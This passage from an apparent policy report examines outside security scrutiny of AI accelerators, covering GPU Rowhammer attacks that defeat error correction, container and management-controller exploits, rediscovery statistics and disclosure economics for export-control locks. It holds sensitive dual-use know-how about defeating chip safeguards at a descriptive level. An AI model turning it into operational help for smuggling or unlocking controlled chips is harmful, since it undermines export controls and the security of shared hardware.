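| GPUBreach | April 2026 | 45 | Took over the host computer with the IOMMU on |
| GDDRHammer | April 2026 | 758 | Took over the host computer with the IOMMU off |
| GPUThor | August 2026 | 114,488 | Took over the host computer with error correction on |

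Memory chips have a built-in defence that looks for rows a program reads unusually often. Earlier attacks evaded it by reading many decoy rows, each about as often as the rows next to their target. GPUThor worked out how the card merges repeated requests and how often the defence acts, which let it read the rows next to its target 6.6 times as often as GPUHammer had.

The jump from 16 to 114,488 flips somewhat exaggerates the improvement, because the two numbers come from separate experiments. When the team ran both methods on the same cards for the same length of time, GPUThor produced 2,602 times as many flips as GPUHammer on the A6000, and 143 times as many on the smaller RTX A5000, where the older method already worked fairly well.

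After GPUHammer, Nvidia advised owners to turn on error correction, which stores extra bits that can repair one wrong bit in each 16-byte block and detect two. With error correction on, GPUThor caused 94 double-bit errors and one triple-bit error in four banks of the A6000. The double-bit errors occurred about once an hour, and each one halted everything on the card until someone reset it.

But the card took about 10 milliseconds to halt, during which the attacking program could use the corrupted data. The triple error was worse because the card treated it as repairable and kept running. The team used each kind of error to take over the host computer, although the double-error attack worked only with the IOMMU off. Finding suitable bits took four days, and the attack itself took under two minutes.

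### Who can do the memory work, and on what

The GPUThor team owned the A6000 but rented the other three cards. The cloud company didn't let the team turn on error correction or find out who had made the memory, so they could test their most important result only on the A6000. They tested four memory banks for 24 hours each, or four days per card. Renting an H100 for four days would cost about $430, which a university can easily afford.

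The attacks haven't worked on data-center memory so far. Lin and colleagues rented several other cards, including Nvidia's A10, L4, L40 and A30 for data centers, tested 1 GB of memory on each, and found no bit flips. They had also found none on an A100 during the GPUHammer work. The A30 and A100 use the same GA100 chip as the CMP 170HX, and all three have stacks of memory inside the package. Lin and colleagues thought the H100 was probably safe from single flips because its memory corrects some errors internally, but they warned that later attacks might flip several bits at once.

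These results could mean that the memory resists Rowhammer, or that its defence works differently and nobody has bypassed it yet. Other researchers have flipped bits in an older type of stacked memory, HBM2, by connecting it to laboratory equipment, which took around 20,000 reads of a row, compared with about 12,000 on the A6000. No such open equipment existed for newer stacked memory when Lin and colleagues published GPUHammer.

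Price still limits how many memory samples researchers can test. Those who study ordinary PCs can buy dozens of memory modules cheaply and test them all in one machine. Graphics memory is soldered in place, so each new sample means buying another card. Lin and colleagues gave this as the reason they had tested so few.

Three of the five attacks came from one laboratory at the University of Toronto, which publishes its code. GPUThor reused the laboratory's GPUBreach code for its own takeover attack. It also used enthusiasts' tools, identifying its memory's maker with LACT, an open-source program for adjusting graphics cards under Linux, and rewriting a small configuration store on its card with a flashing program from TechPowerUp. This reuse of code and tools looks a little like a console-hacking community, but it is much smaller and its members are paid.

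Some of that money came from the Communications Security Establishment, Canada's signals intelligence service, which helped fund GPUHammer and GPUBreach, according to the project website and the University of Toronto's *U of T researchers discover graphics card vulnerability* (2026). The research is public, although state agencies generally keep their own attacks secret.

The Toronto researchers reported GPUHammer to Nvidia in January 2025, and Nvidia confirmed the flaw and published a security notice that July. They reported GPUBreach in November 2025 to Nvidia, Google, Amazon and Microsoft. Google paid them a bounty, and Nvidia said it might update its guidance. They reported GPUThor on 29 April 2026, and Nvidia asked them to wait until 25 August to publish. Nvidia issued its notice on 21 August, according to The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against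 Rowhammer*. Nvidia can't repair memory chips it has already sold, but it can tell owners which settings to use.

The attacker in nearly all this work is a malicious customer or an ordinary program trying to gain more control. The GPUThor paper describes one exception, warranty fraud by a card's owner. A card marks itself as defective after nine uncorrectable errors in one bank, and the A6000 reached that point within 18 hours. A dishonest owner could therefore wear out a card deliberately and request a replacement.

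A smuggler might find bit flips more valuable for bypassing firmware restrictions. According to Gu and colleagues, the H100's control processor loads its main firmware into the accelerator's own memory and then checks the signature. If that firmware enforced a licence or a bandwidth limit, an owner might be able to corrupt it after the check. Nobody has publicly demonstrated this, and these experiments have so far produced no bit flips in the kind of memory the attack would target.

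### Security companies and Nvidia's own attackers

Security companies have mostly attacked the software that cloud providers use to share accelerators. In May 2025, researchers from the cloud-security company Wiz won $30,000 for exploiting a flaw in Nvidia's Container Toolkit at Pwn2Own Berlin, a contest in which people break into products and report the flaws to their makers. The toolkit lets containers, which are packaged programs isolated from others on the same machine, use an accelerator. The flaw let a malicious container take control of the whole server, including other customers' work. Nvidia released a fix in July.

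Wiz had found a similar escape in the same toolkit in 2024. At the 2025 contest, several other teams broke into Triton, an Nvidia program for running trained AI models, though Nvidia already knew about some of the flaws they used. Outsiders find so many flaws in this software partly because they can study it without a data-center accelerator and because Nvidia can usually patch it within weeks or months.

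Nvidia also has a team that attacks the equipment around its chips. Nvidia's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* describes the team's work on the baseboard management controller, a small separate computer on a server's circuit board. Administrators use it to restart a server, install firmware and watch temperatures remotely, even when the server is switched off. Nvidia's H100 servers have one.

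The team examined firmware from American Megatrends (AMI), which supplies many server makers. The team had no source code and worked from a copy of the firmware taken from a device. It found 18 flaws and wrote nine working exploits.

Some of the mistakes were elementary. The login code compared usernames one character at a time and stopped at the first wrong one, so the response time revealed how much of a guess was right. The controller encrypted stored passwords but kept the keys next to them. Another flaw let an attacker run code before logging in, and the firmware lacked protections that have been standard on PCs for years. From the controller, the team could reach the server's operating system and turn off the server's secure boot.

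AMI fixed the flaws in its product after Nvidia reported them. Nvidia also published its own security advisories so that customers wouldn't have to wait for AMI's. Nvidia presumably attacks its own boot ROMs and security processors too, but it has much less reason to publish those findings.

Nvidia's findings matter for export controls because a tracking system might rely on the server to report where its accelerators are. The server's owner can control its software without exploiting a flaw, and so could tamper with these reports. A flaw in the management controller could let an outsider tamper with them too.

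### What the makers pay

Apple publishes prices for particular attacks on the iPhone, but accelerator makers have offered outside researchers smaller rewards and described them in less detail. For years, Nvidia offered public credit for reported flaws but no payment. AMD opened a public bounty program in 2024, with awards of up to $30,000 for flaws in its products. Google opened one for its cloud services the same year, with a top award of about $101,000. It also paid the GPUBreach team for a flaw in another company's hardware. Companies revise these terms often, but none of the three is known to have advertised a specific price for breaking an accelerator's boot ROM.

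AMD's top award of $30,000 is attractive for a software flaw that a researcher can find with ordinary equipment, but it is a poor return on hardware work. A researcher who destroys two used H100 cards has lost about $36,000 and may have found nothing to report. A company or university can absorb that loss, but it would probably need a reason besides the bounty to risk it.

### Which layers have outsiders examined?

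The table below is ordered roughly from the software a customer sees down to the silicon. It includes the two attacks on the CMP 170HX mining card. Nvidia's work on the management controller counts as outside work here because AMI wrote the firmware.

| Layer | Published outside work | What the researchers used |
|---|---|---|
| Container software | Wiz's escapes, 2024 and 2025 | Software that data centers use |
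| Driver | Gu and colleagues' study of data routes, and a driver flaw in the GPUBreach work | An H100 for the first, mainly a workstation card for the second |
| Memory | Five Rowhammer attacks | Workstation and gaming cards, with no flips on the data-center cards that the Toronto group tested |
| Management controller | Nvidia's 18 flaws in AMI firmware | Data-center server firmware |
| Security-processor firmware | Jon Pry's attack, and Gu and colleagues' observations from outside | A mining card for the attack, an H100 for the observations |
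| Boot ROM and fuses | Kate's attack on the fuses, with no known break of a current boot ROM | A mining card |
| Package | No known published attack | None |

Researchers have attacked the software layers on products that data centers actually use. The only successful public attacks on the security processors and fuses were on the GA100, a chip from 2020. The package may have had no public examination. The table covers only Nvidia's products and the servers around them. It leaves out the rental-only chips from Google and Amazon, which are even harder to study.

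Hardware-enabled mechanisms would depend mostly on the bottom three rows. A location check needs a key from the fuses and a security processor to use it. Firmware or fuses would enforce licences and bandwidth limits. Only a tracking program on the server, which the owner can switch off, would run in the better-examined layers.

A lack of published attacks doesn't show that these layers are weak. Nvidia has good reason to test them, and the H100 has a newer security design than the A100. However, the GA100 had serious flaws in both its signed firmware and its fuses. Flaws in one old chip are weak evidence about its successors, but they are almost the only public evidence of how well Nvidia secures this part of an accelerator.

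Researchers exclude the package more often than any other layer, reasoning that opening it would probably ruin the chip. That risk protects a location check fairly well, because each H100 has its own key. A smuggler who destroys a chip to extract its key gains only the identity of an accelerator that no longer works, and each of the smuggler's other chips would still have to pass the check with its own key.

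The defence fails if someone learns to open the package without breaking the chip, or if the opened chip reveals something all the others share, such as a mistake in the boot ROM.

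## What is lost without a public community, and does anyone gain?

Public scrutiny helps the manufacturer fix its chips, but attackers can read the same findings. If it helped both sides equally, the lack of a public community would make little difference to security. Which side loses more without it depends on who can test the chips, who can repair them, and how long a flaw stays secret.

### When openness helps both sides equally

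Ross Anderson, a security engineer at Cambridge University, argued in *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* (2002) that openness helps attackers and defenders equally under ideal conditions. He called a system open if outsiders could easily find its flaws and closed if they couldn't. A product might be open because its maker publishes the source code or because the hardware is easy to take apart.

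His argument uses a model that engineers developed to predict how reliable software becomes with testing. Suppose a product has many flaws, and flaw $i$ has a small chance $E_i$ of showing up in any one random test. The chance that it stays hidden through $t$ tests is $e^{-E_i t}$. Testers find the easy flaws first and the manufacturer removes them, so the remaining ones are harder and harder to find. When Anderson and his colleagues added up the remaining flaws, the chance that the next test would find one came to roughly

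$$E \approx \frac{K}{t},$$

where $K$ depends on how good the product was to begin with. Halving the chance of failure therefore takes twice as much testing.

Now suppose the manufacturer hides the source code, which makes every flaw $\lambda$ times harder to find. Each of an attacker's attempts is $\lambda$ times less likely to succeed. But if the friendly testers worked under the same handicap, their $t$ tests did only as much good as $t/\lambda$ tests, so they left more flaws behind. The attacker's rate of success is

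$$\frac{1}{\lambda} \times \frac{K}{t/\lambda} = \frac{K}{t},$$

the same as before. If $\lambda$ is 5, for example, 10,000 hours of testing remove only as many flaws as 2,000 hours would have, but the attacker's hours are also worth a fifth as much.

Anderson claimed this only for ideal systems. A later paper of his, *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)*, lists the conditions the result needs. The product must have enough flaws for statistics to apply, the flaws must be independent, testers must find them at random, and the manufacturer must fix each one as soon as someone finds it. The algebra also needs $\lambda$ to be the same for both sides. He thought the result was useful mainly because it directs attention to whichever condition fails.

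For accelerators, the equal handicap fails most clearly. An independent researcher may have one borrowed H100 and can't risk breaking it. The smuggler who ordered 2,400 chips through a Malaysian shell company could destroy 50 of them in experiments and lose about 2% of the shipment. If friendly testers have a handicap $\lambda_d$ and attackers have a handicap $\lambda_a$, the attacker's rate becomes

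$$\frac{\lambda_d}{\lambda_a} \times \frac{K}{t}.$$

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that high prices make friendly testing 20 times harder but hostile testing only twice as hard. Attackers' speed at finding flaws, relative to friendly testers, is then ten times what it would be without the price barrier. Any barrier that hinders researchers more than smugglers will favour the smugglers. Consoles are cheap enough to put the two sides on nearly equal terms.

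Nvidia has plenty of chips and its own source code, so friendly testing continues without outsiders. But outsiders can add a lot in Anderson's model, which describes a product that dozens of paid staff test with the source code before tens of thousands of outsiders test it without. If there are 50 staff and 20,000 outsiders, and each outsider is one-hundredth as effective as a staff member, the outsiders do as much testing as 200 staff, or four-fifths of the total.

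Accelerators have many users who report ordinary faults, but hardly any of them test the security of the boot ROM or the fuses. Nvidia therefore pays for nearly all the friendly security testing these parts get. Anderson notes that paid evaluators are often much worse at finding flaws than the people who attack a product after its release. One of his examples is a group of German students who put considerable energy into breaking Sky TV's encryption after it left them with no legal way to watch *Star Trek*.

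The condition that the manufacturer fixes each flaw immediately also fails, because nobody can change a boot ROM in a finished chip. There may be too few flaws for statistics to apply. The Xbox One's boot ROM had only about 19 kilobytes of code, which might contain one serious flaw or none.

Scrutiny is more useful when a system has few flaws. Anderson imagines a system with a million flaws, each of which takes a billion hours of testing to find on average. An attacker needs only one flaw and finds one in about 1,000 hours. A defender who tests for a million hours finds about 1,000 flaws, so the chance that they include the attacker's is only about one in 1,000. But if a boot ROM has two flaws, finding one lets designers remove half of them from the next design. A public community would therefore probably do more good by examining the small, fixed code at the bottom of an accelerator than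 the huge body of software above it.

### How long does a secret flaw stay secret?

A flaw that only an attacker knows about remains useful until somebody else finds and reports it. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a study from the American research institute RAND, measured how often this happens. It used a private collection of flaws of the kind a government might hold, and found that outsiders independently discovered and published about 5.7% of the flaws in such a collection each year.

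RAND's data were unusual but limited. *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) points out that the collection had 207 flaws from 14 years, with accurate dates for only about 127. About 60% affected closed-source software, mostly Microsoft's. RAND never released the collection, so nobody else can check the result.

Herr and colleagues measured rediscovery differently, by counting how often two separate parties reported the same serious flaw to a program's maker. The table below gives their revised results. OpenSSL is a widely used encryption library.

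| Software | Period | Serious flaws | Reported by more than one party | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | 2009–2017 | 1,798 | 195 | 10.8% |
| Android | 2015–2016 | 352 | 77 | 21.9% |
| Firefox | 2012–2016 | 472 | 66 | 14.0% |
| OpenSSL | 2014–2016 | 57 | 2 | 3.5% |
| All four | 2009–2017 | 2,679 | 340 | 12.7% |

The first version of the paper gave higher rates for Chrome and Firefox. The team later found that some of the Chrome duplicates came from Google's automated testing system reporting the same flaw twice, or from one person filing several reports. It then checked the records by hand and counted only reports from different parties.

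Other errors make the count too low. People have little reason to report a flaw once a fix is public, so the count mostly stops when the manufacturer releases one. Record-keeping is also uneven. Two groups found Heartbleed, OpenSSL's most famous flaw, within days of each other in 2014, after it had been in the code for years, but OpenSSL's records credit only one of them.

The RAND figure fits accelerators better because it measures how often the public finds something that a capable attacker already has. Herr and colleagues counted rediscovery by any two finders, who often reported flaws that were easy to find. But both studies cover software that many people examine, and far fewer people examine an accelerator's security processor. Herr and colleagues also mention a simulation by the bug-bounty company HackerOne and researchers at Harvard and MIT, in which the rediscovery rate was 9% for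 immature software and below 1% for mature code. HackerOne and the researchers hadn't published a formal paper on the simulation, but a rate of about 1% seems plausible for an accelerator's boot ROM.

If a flaw has the same chance $r$ of rediscovery every year, the chance that it is still secret after $n$ years is $(1-r)^n$. At the RAND rate, this is $0.943^3$, or about 84%, after three years. The table also includes a rate of 15%, which is within the range Herr and colleagues found for the three largest programs.

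| Yearly rediscovery rate | Still secret after three years | Still secret after six years |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 97% | 94% |
| 5.7% | 84% | 70% |
| 15% | 61% | 38% |

An accelerator is useful for the most advanced training for about five or six years after launch. At the RAND rate, an attacker who found a flaw on launch day could probably use it in secret for that whole period. Even at 15% a year, an attacker with three independent flaws would have about a 94% chance of keeping at least one secret for three years.

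In practice, the rate of rediscovery isn't constant. More than 60% of the duplicate reports for Chrome and Android came within a month of the first report, partly because duplicates stopped being counted once a flaw was fixed, but also because several people tend to find easy flaws quickly. A flaw that has stayed secret for a year is therefore probably harder to find than average, and more likely to stay secret for another year than the table suggests.

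Ablon and Bogart also estimated that a secret flaw lasts 6.9 years on average before it becomes public. A quarter of the flaws lasted less than about 18 months and another quarter more than 9.5 years, according to *The Life and Times of Zero-Day Vulnerabilities and Their Exploits*, a copy of the study's main findings on the Infowarrior mailing list. Logan Brown, whose company sold flaws to governments and other customers, told Motherboard that in his experience the average was closer to one year (*Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds*).

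An upgrade can also make a software flaw obsolete even if nobody was trying to fix it (The Intercept, 2017). This can't happen to a flaw in an accelerator's boot ROM, because that code never changes. Whoever holds the exploit can keep using it on every chip already sold, even after someone else has found the flaw.

### Does finding flaws improve security at all?

Finding flaws takes a lot of work, and some security researchers have doubted that it makes software safer. In *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2004), Rescorla argued that publishing a flaw might cause more attacks than it prevents. Many users install fixes slowly or never, while attackers learn about the flaw the day its finder publishes it.

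Rescorla compared two costs. $C_{pub}$ is the damage attackers do after a flaw becomes public, and $C_{priv}$ is the damage they do while they alone know about it. Someone who finds a flaw and publishes it causes $C_{pub}$. Someone who stays silent causes no damage unless an attacker later finds the same flaw, which happens with probability $p_r$. In that case the attacker first uses it in secret, and it then becomes public anyway. Publishing therefore reduces the expected damage only if

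$$p_r(C_{priv} + C_{pub}) > C_{pub}.$$

If attackers have a 10% chance of finding the flaw, publishing it is justified only if secret use would do more than nine times as much damage as public use. Rescorla thought this unlikely. He expected secret attacks to be fewer and short-lived, because a victim would eventually notice one and report it.

He also looked for evidence that years of finding flaws had left fewer to find. He started with 1,678 flaws from a public database and examined four operating systems, including Windows NT 4.0 and Solaris 2.5.1. The rate of finding new flaws showed no clear decline. In the most favourable reading of his data, it took about two and a half years to find half the flaws in a program, while in the least favourable, the supply was effectively endless. In that case, an attacker is very unlikely to find the same flaw as a friendly researcher, so fixing it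 achieves almost nothing.

In 2005 Andy Ozment, also at Cambridge, replied with better data in *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting*. He objected that the database often recorded the wrong date for when a flaw entered a program or when someone found it. He traced the age of flaws in one version of OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and found signs that the supply of flaws was shrinking. A larger study with Stuart Schechter the next year found a slower decline that started later. Ozment also found that Microsoft credited more than one finder for the same flaw just under 8% of the time, a rate too high to ignore.

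A later study of Chromium and Firefox, *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (2023), adds that a report is more valuable if an attacker would otherwise have exploited the flaw before another friendly researcher reported it. One missing report may not matter much for Chrome, which has many friendly researchers, but it could matter more for an accelerator's boot ROM, where there may be no other friendly researcher to report the flaw.

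Rescorla's inequality gives a different answer for a governed accelerator, because the people who use a flaw own the chips. He assumed that secret attacks would soon be discovered because victims watch their own computers. An owner who removes an export-control lock from his own accelerators has no victim watching them. He could use the flaw in secret for years, so $C_{priv}$ may be as large as $C_{pub}$. The owner may also have thousands of chips and a lot of money, which raises $p_r$. At $p_r = 0.9$, publication is worthwhile if secret use does at least about 11% as much damage as public use.

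The inequality also assumes that publication leads to a fix, so it favours publication too much when the flaw is in a boot ROM. Owners who already know how to use the flaw can carry on, and other owners can copy them. Publication still lets the manufacturer correct its next chip and governments learn that the lock no longer works. The second benefit may be larger, because a government that wrongly trusts a lock might approve exports it would otherwise have refused, or send its inspectors elsewhere.

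### What an unbroken record proves

Nobody has publicly broken an H100's boot ROM. How reassuring this is depends on how likely someone would have been to find and publish a serious flaw if one existed.

Suppose 80 of 100 chip designs have a serious flaw. If many people examine each design, so that each flaw has a 90% chance of becoming public, they expose 72 of the flawed designs. Of the 28 designs left with a clean record, 8 are flawed, so a design with a clean record has a 29% chance of a serious flaw. If hardly anyone looks, and each flaw has only a 10% chance of becoming public, outsiders expose 8 designs. Of the 92 left with a clean record, 72 are flawed, so the chance is 78%, barely below the original 80%.

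In general, if $p$ is the chance of a serious flaw beforehand and $q$ is the chance that scrutiny would have exposed it, the chance that an unbroken design has a flaw is

$$\frac{p(1-q)}{1-pq}.$$

| Chance of a flaw beforehand | After weak scrutiny ($q = 0.1$) | After moderate scrutiny ($q = 0.5$) | After strong scrutiny ($q = 0.9$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 78% | 67% | 29% |
| 50% | 47% | 33% | 9% |
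| 20% | 18% | 11% | 2% |

Only published findings count towards $q$. A hundred engineers at an intelligence agency could study the H100 for years without making its public record any more informative, because they would keep their findings secret. Nvidia's private testing lowers $p$ by letting the company remove flaws before release, but outsiders can't easily tell by how much and have to take Nvidia's word for it.

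For the container software around accelerators, $q$ is fairly high, because security companies examine it every year and publish what they find. $q$ is probably very low for the security processors, fuses and package, which outsiders have examined least. The A100's silicon also had serious flaws throughout the six years in which none were publicly reported.

The special processors that banks use to protect cash-machine PINs had a clean record for much longer. According to Anderson, they had existed for about 20 years with hardly any attention from outside the payment industry, although some manuals were available online. In late 2000 researchers published the first attacks, and $q$ suddenly rose, although the devices were no worse than before. Other people started looking and soon found many more attacks, until the technology was, in Anderson's judgement, largely ineffective.

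### Police radios

TETRA, a radio system for police forces, armies, airports and power companies, is a more recent example. The European standards body ETSI developed it in the 1990s, and organisations in more than 100 countries adopted it. ETSI showed the encryption algorithms only to manufacturers and other approved parties that signed confidentiality agreements. Hobbyists wrote free software for receiving unencrypted TETRA signals, but for more than two decades nobody published the algorithms.

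Three researchers at a small Dutch company, Midnight Blue, eventually bought a Motorola radio and broke into the protected part of its processor, where they found the algorithms. They told the Dutch authorities in 2021 and waited until July 2023 to publish, to give users time to prepare.

One of the algorithms, TEA1, officially used an 80-bit key, but a hidden step reduced it to 32 bits. The number of possible keys fell from $2^{80}$, about a trillion trillion, to $2^{32}$, about 4.3 billion. An ordinary computer can try them all within minutes. TEA1 was mainly for commercial users and export. The researchers didn't find the same weakness in TEA2, which European police forces use.

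ETSI denied that the reduction was a backdoor and said it reflected 1990s export rules. Some insiders evidently knew about it, though the people who relied on TETRA radios for secrecy were less likely to. In a 2006 American diplomatic cable that WikiLeaks later published, a manufacturer hoping to sell the radios to Iran assured officials that the encryption was weaker than 40 bits.

After the 2023 disclosure, ETSI advised users of the weak algorithm to add a second layer of end-to-end encryption between radios. Midnight Blue then examined one product that did this and published the results in August 2025. The product used a well-regarded algorithm with a 128-bit key, but the key was again reduced, this time to 56 bits. The researchers couldn't establish how many organisations used this version. They also reported that ETSI's fix for another of the 2023 flaws didn't work.

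The second layer, which people had been recommending as the remedy, had the same kind of weakness as the first. As with the bank processors, the first published break led others to look closer and find more problems. Without a community, a whole group of related mistakes can therefore stay hidden, because nobody publishes the first break that would show others where to look.

TETRA is an imperfect comparison. A police radio costs much less than an H100, so secrecy and lack of interest probably protected it more than price did. Midnight Blue, a professional company, found the flaws, so the discovery didn't require a hobbyist community. People also remember TETRA because it turned out to be weak. Some equally obscure systems may be secure, but no one has examined them closely enough to know which.

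### The case for silence

There is a serious argument that a public break of a governed accelerator isn't worth having, although the points above depend on its being worthwhile. Hobbyists like to turn a discovery into a tool that strangers can use, and smugglers would be among them.

Rescorla cites research on computer break-ins by Browne and colleagues, who found that attacks were fairly rare when only a description of a flaw was available and increased dramatically once someone released a tool. Similarly, for the CMP 170HX mining card, Pry's paper was useful to experts, but CMPUnlocker let even an owner with no background in computing recover the card's hidden memory. If someone released a comparable tool for a governed accelerator, any smuggler could unlock chips without hiring an engineer, and Chinese repair shops could offer unlocking as a routine service.

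Withholding an exploit tool after publishing a flaw only helps if nobody else builds one. Andrew Huang kept the first Xbox's secret key to himself but described how to extract it, and other people followed his instructions. Large communities are especially good at this kind of follow-up work. Accelerators have no such community, which gives them some protection even after a researcher publishes a flaw, since fewer volunteers are waiting to turn the paper into a tool.

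The case for keeping a flaw secret is stronger when the flaw is in a boot ROM. When a researcher publishes a web browser flaw, most users can install a fix within weeks. An exported accelerator's boot ROM cannot be patched, so publishing a flaw in it helps smugglers without protecting any chip already abroad.

A flaw also doesn't have to stay secret forever. If a government wants to delay a rival's most advanced AI training by five years, a flaw that stays secret for six does the policy no harm. At the RAND rate of 5.7%, a flaw has about a 70% chance of staying secret that long. The rarity of rediscovery, which lets attackers use a secret flaw for years, also lets a friendly researcher or the manufacturer protect a flawed lock for years by saying nothing.

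The argument depends on the rediscovery rate being as low for a hostile government as for the public, which the published studies don't show. Ablon and Bogart measured how often the public found flaws that a well-equipped group already had. Nobody has published a measurement of how often a government finds flaws that a friendly researcher is keeping secret. A government that wants to unlock one particular chip can assign a full-time team to it, so its rate could be far higher.

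### Whom does silence stop?

In an essay on hardware-enabled mechanisms, the security researcher Chris Rohlf (2024) argues that designers should expect a government adversary to find and exploit any flaw in them, even if no public community is publishing flaws. He notes that Apple's Secure Enclave, the part of an iPhone that protects its keys, has held up fairly well against attack. But he thinks this is weak evidence that export-control locks would hold up too, because an adversary would spend far more money on breaking them than anyone spends on jailbreaking a phone.

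He says a government can buy many chips and attack them physically. It can also extract the firmware and search it for mistakes, and he doubts that disguising the code would provide any real security. Finally, it can try to steal the source code or break into the computers of the engineers who write it. These last two methods don't depend on outsiders' research.

Rohlf proposes ruling out cheap class breaks. If the owner has to extract a different secret from each chip with specialised equipment, the cost grows with the number of chips. Class breaks are the flaws with which a public tool does the most damage, and also the ones most worth a government's effort to find.

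Rohlf may be too pessimistic in treating discovery as certain. The Xbox One's boot ROM went more than twelve years without a public break, and a government team could also fail, or succeed only after the chip is obsolete. But his assumption is sensible for anyone designing a lock, since the designer can't know which adversaries have succeeded. It is less useful for deciding whether to publish a particular flaw, because that requires estimating how likely adversaries are to find it.

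An owner with enough chips could profit from paying for a private break. If developing the break costs $F$ and unlocking adds $v$ to the value of each chip, the owner needs more than $F/v$ chips, ignoring the cost of applying the break. Based on the gap between rental prices for the H800 and the H100, unlocking an H800 would be worth at most about $3,750 a year, or roughly $11,000 over three years. The table below takes $v$ as $10,000 and uses three guesses for $F$.

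| Cost of developing a break | Chips needed to recover it |
|---|---|
| $1 million | 100 |
| $5 million | 500 |
| $50 million | 5,000 |

If the crack cost $5 million, a smuggler with 50 accelerators would have to spend $100,000 per chip and would give up. The smuggler with 2,400 chips would spend about $2,100 per chip and make a large profit. A big AI company could afford even the $50 million version, and a government wouldn't need to make a profit. Publishing a tool reduces $F$ to almost nothing for everyone, so it mainly helps small smugglers.

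Large owners may also sell a break to small ones. Commercial groups sold devices for opening the Nintendo Switch, and brokers sell iPhone flaws to governments. Sellers have a reason to limit their customers, because each extra buyer makes a leak more likely, and a leak lets the manufacturer fix its next chip. But a seller that has already recovered its costs might as well sell an unpatchable break to everyone.

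The lack of a public cracking community therefore hinders small owners most, while the largest AI training runs need tens of thousands of accelerators in one place. If the policy is meant to stop those runs, the lack of a community mostly affects people who were never going to carry one out. It is more useful for a treaty that limits a country's total computing power, because many small groups of unlocked chips could add up to a large amount.

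AI models may also be making private breaks cheaper, since one designed Kate's circuit board. If such help cuts the cost from $5 million to $1 million, an owner needs only 100 chips instead of 500 to make a break worthwhile, and keeping methods unpublished stops fewer people.

Some parties gain from the absence of a public cracking community, whatever happens to export controls. Nvidia can sell the same silicon at several prices as long as its feature locks hold, and it avoids the embarrassment of a public break. An intelligence agency with a secret way into other people's accelerators can keep using it. Ordinary customers have less reason to want this. A hospital that processes confidential patient data on a rented H100 wants to know if the chip's protection has failed, even though it has no interest in unlocking the chip itself.

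### Losing people and public knowledge

A cracking community also trains people, and the loss of that training is harder to measure than a missed flaw. Many console hackers learned by reading other people's notes and repeating their experiments on machines they could afford to break. Some later worked in computer security. Accelerators offer much less of this training. Someone who wants to learn how the H100's security processor works can read a few academic papers and Nvidia's patents, but will find no teardown with thousands of comments from people who have experimented on their own boards.

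The lack of shared notes also slows down professionals, because every new research team has to repeat some basic work. Gu and colleagues had a server with eight H100s and still had to guess which processor signs the chip's attestation reports. If the chip were in a popular console, volunteers would probably have answered that question years earlier.

A larger group would also find different flaws. Anderson notes that after one person has tested a program until it seems very reliable, a second person will quickly find several new flaws. People choose tests that suit their skills, equipment and interests, so a small group of professionals with similar training may keep missing the same mistake. Somebody found one flaw in the first Xbox by testing an assumption that Microsoft's engineers had made about the processor.

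Manufacturers may also respond to flaws more slowly. Anderson's group found that makers of security products often kept quiet about flaws and released fixes only when publicity forced them to. The group once gave a manufacturer nine months' notice before publishing a flaw, and the company spent all of it arguing about which department was to blame. A company that expects hundreds of hobbyists to examine its next chip has a reason to settle such arguments sooner.

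The loss of skilled people is only partial, because the skills transfer between devices. Someone who learned fault injection on a console could adapt it to an accelerator. Hobbyists used one form of it on the Xbox 360 in 2011, and Kate used another on the mining card. Knowledge of a particular chip transfers much less well. An expert who received an H100 tomorrow would know how to build the equipment, but would still have to work out where to connect it, what the chip does at each moment during start-up, and which of its thousand or so readable registers matter.

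## Can the missing scrutiny be supplied in other ways?

Other arrangements can replace part of what a hobbyist community does. They differ in who gets the hardware, which layers those people can reach, how long they can work and whether they can publish. A prize for hacking a cheap chip led outsiders to break its secure boot and read its protected memory within five months. No arrangement is known to have given outsiders the same freedom with a current accelerator.

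### Lending hardware to a critic

In April 1993 the United States government proposed the Clipper chip, which encrypted telephone calls but let police with a warrant listen in. Clipper is probably the closest precedent for a governed accelerator, because it contained a function that served the government and the owner might want to defeat.

Before two Clipper devices could communicate, they exchanged a 128-bit block called the Law Enforcement Access Field. It contained the sending chip's 32-bit serial number, the 80-bit key for the conversation and a 16-bit checksum meant to expose altered or invented blocks. The chip encrypted the conversation key with a second key that the government also held. A receiving chip would not decrypt anything until it got a block with a valid checksum.

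Matt Blaze, then a young researcher at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, had managed to get two Clipper telephones. To experiment on them, he would have had to remove the chip and work out what each of its pins did. Blaze (2011) recalls in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* that the National Security Agency (NSA), which designed the system, spared him this work by giving him samples of Tessera, a newer card that had the same escrow functions and plugged into a computer. The agency asked him only to play with the card and perhaps find interesting uses for it, and it agreed that he could publish. According to a news item archived by the EFF, he worked unpaid and without a formal contract.

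Blaze fed the card altered blocks to see which it would accept. It rejected any block with a single bit changed, and any block left over from an earlier conversation key. But a receiving chip didn't know the sender's secrets, so it couldn't check the serial number or the encrypted key directly. Everything depended on the checksum, and a random block had a valid one with probability

$$\frac{1}{2^{16}} = \frac{1}{65{,}536}.$$

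A program that kept trying random blocks would therefore need 65,536 attempts on average. Blaze's 1994 paper put each attempt at about 38 milliseconds, so the average search would take about 42 minutes. The other chip would accept the forged block and communicate normally, but police who intercepted the block would recover a useless key.

NIST (1994), the government's standards institute, replied that the system still met its basic design objective. AT&T, which sold the telephones, argued that Clipper worked in real time while Tessera handled stored data. This was reasonable, because few callers would wait 42 minutes for a connection. Clipper faded over the next few years, though Blaze thinks it would have failed anyway because of its cost and the danger of keeping everyone's keys in one place.

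NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, a statement opposing mandatory controls in its chips, cites Clipper as a warning that built-in controls help attackers. The flaw Blaze found in Clipper supports a narrower conclusion, because it let owners escape the government's control but didn't expose anyone's calls to strangers. A location check or licence on an accelerator could fail in the same way.

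Blaze needed only a working card, its ordinary interface and permission to publish. He never opened the chip, and the NSA kept the chip's cipher classified until 1998. Nvidia could offer similar access cheaply by lending a few academics an accelerator with a trial version of the licensing function. They could test the function's rules but would learn little about the fuses or the boot ROM.

### Voting machines and research phones

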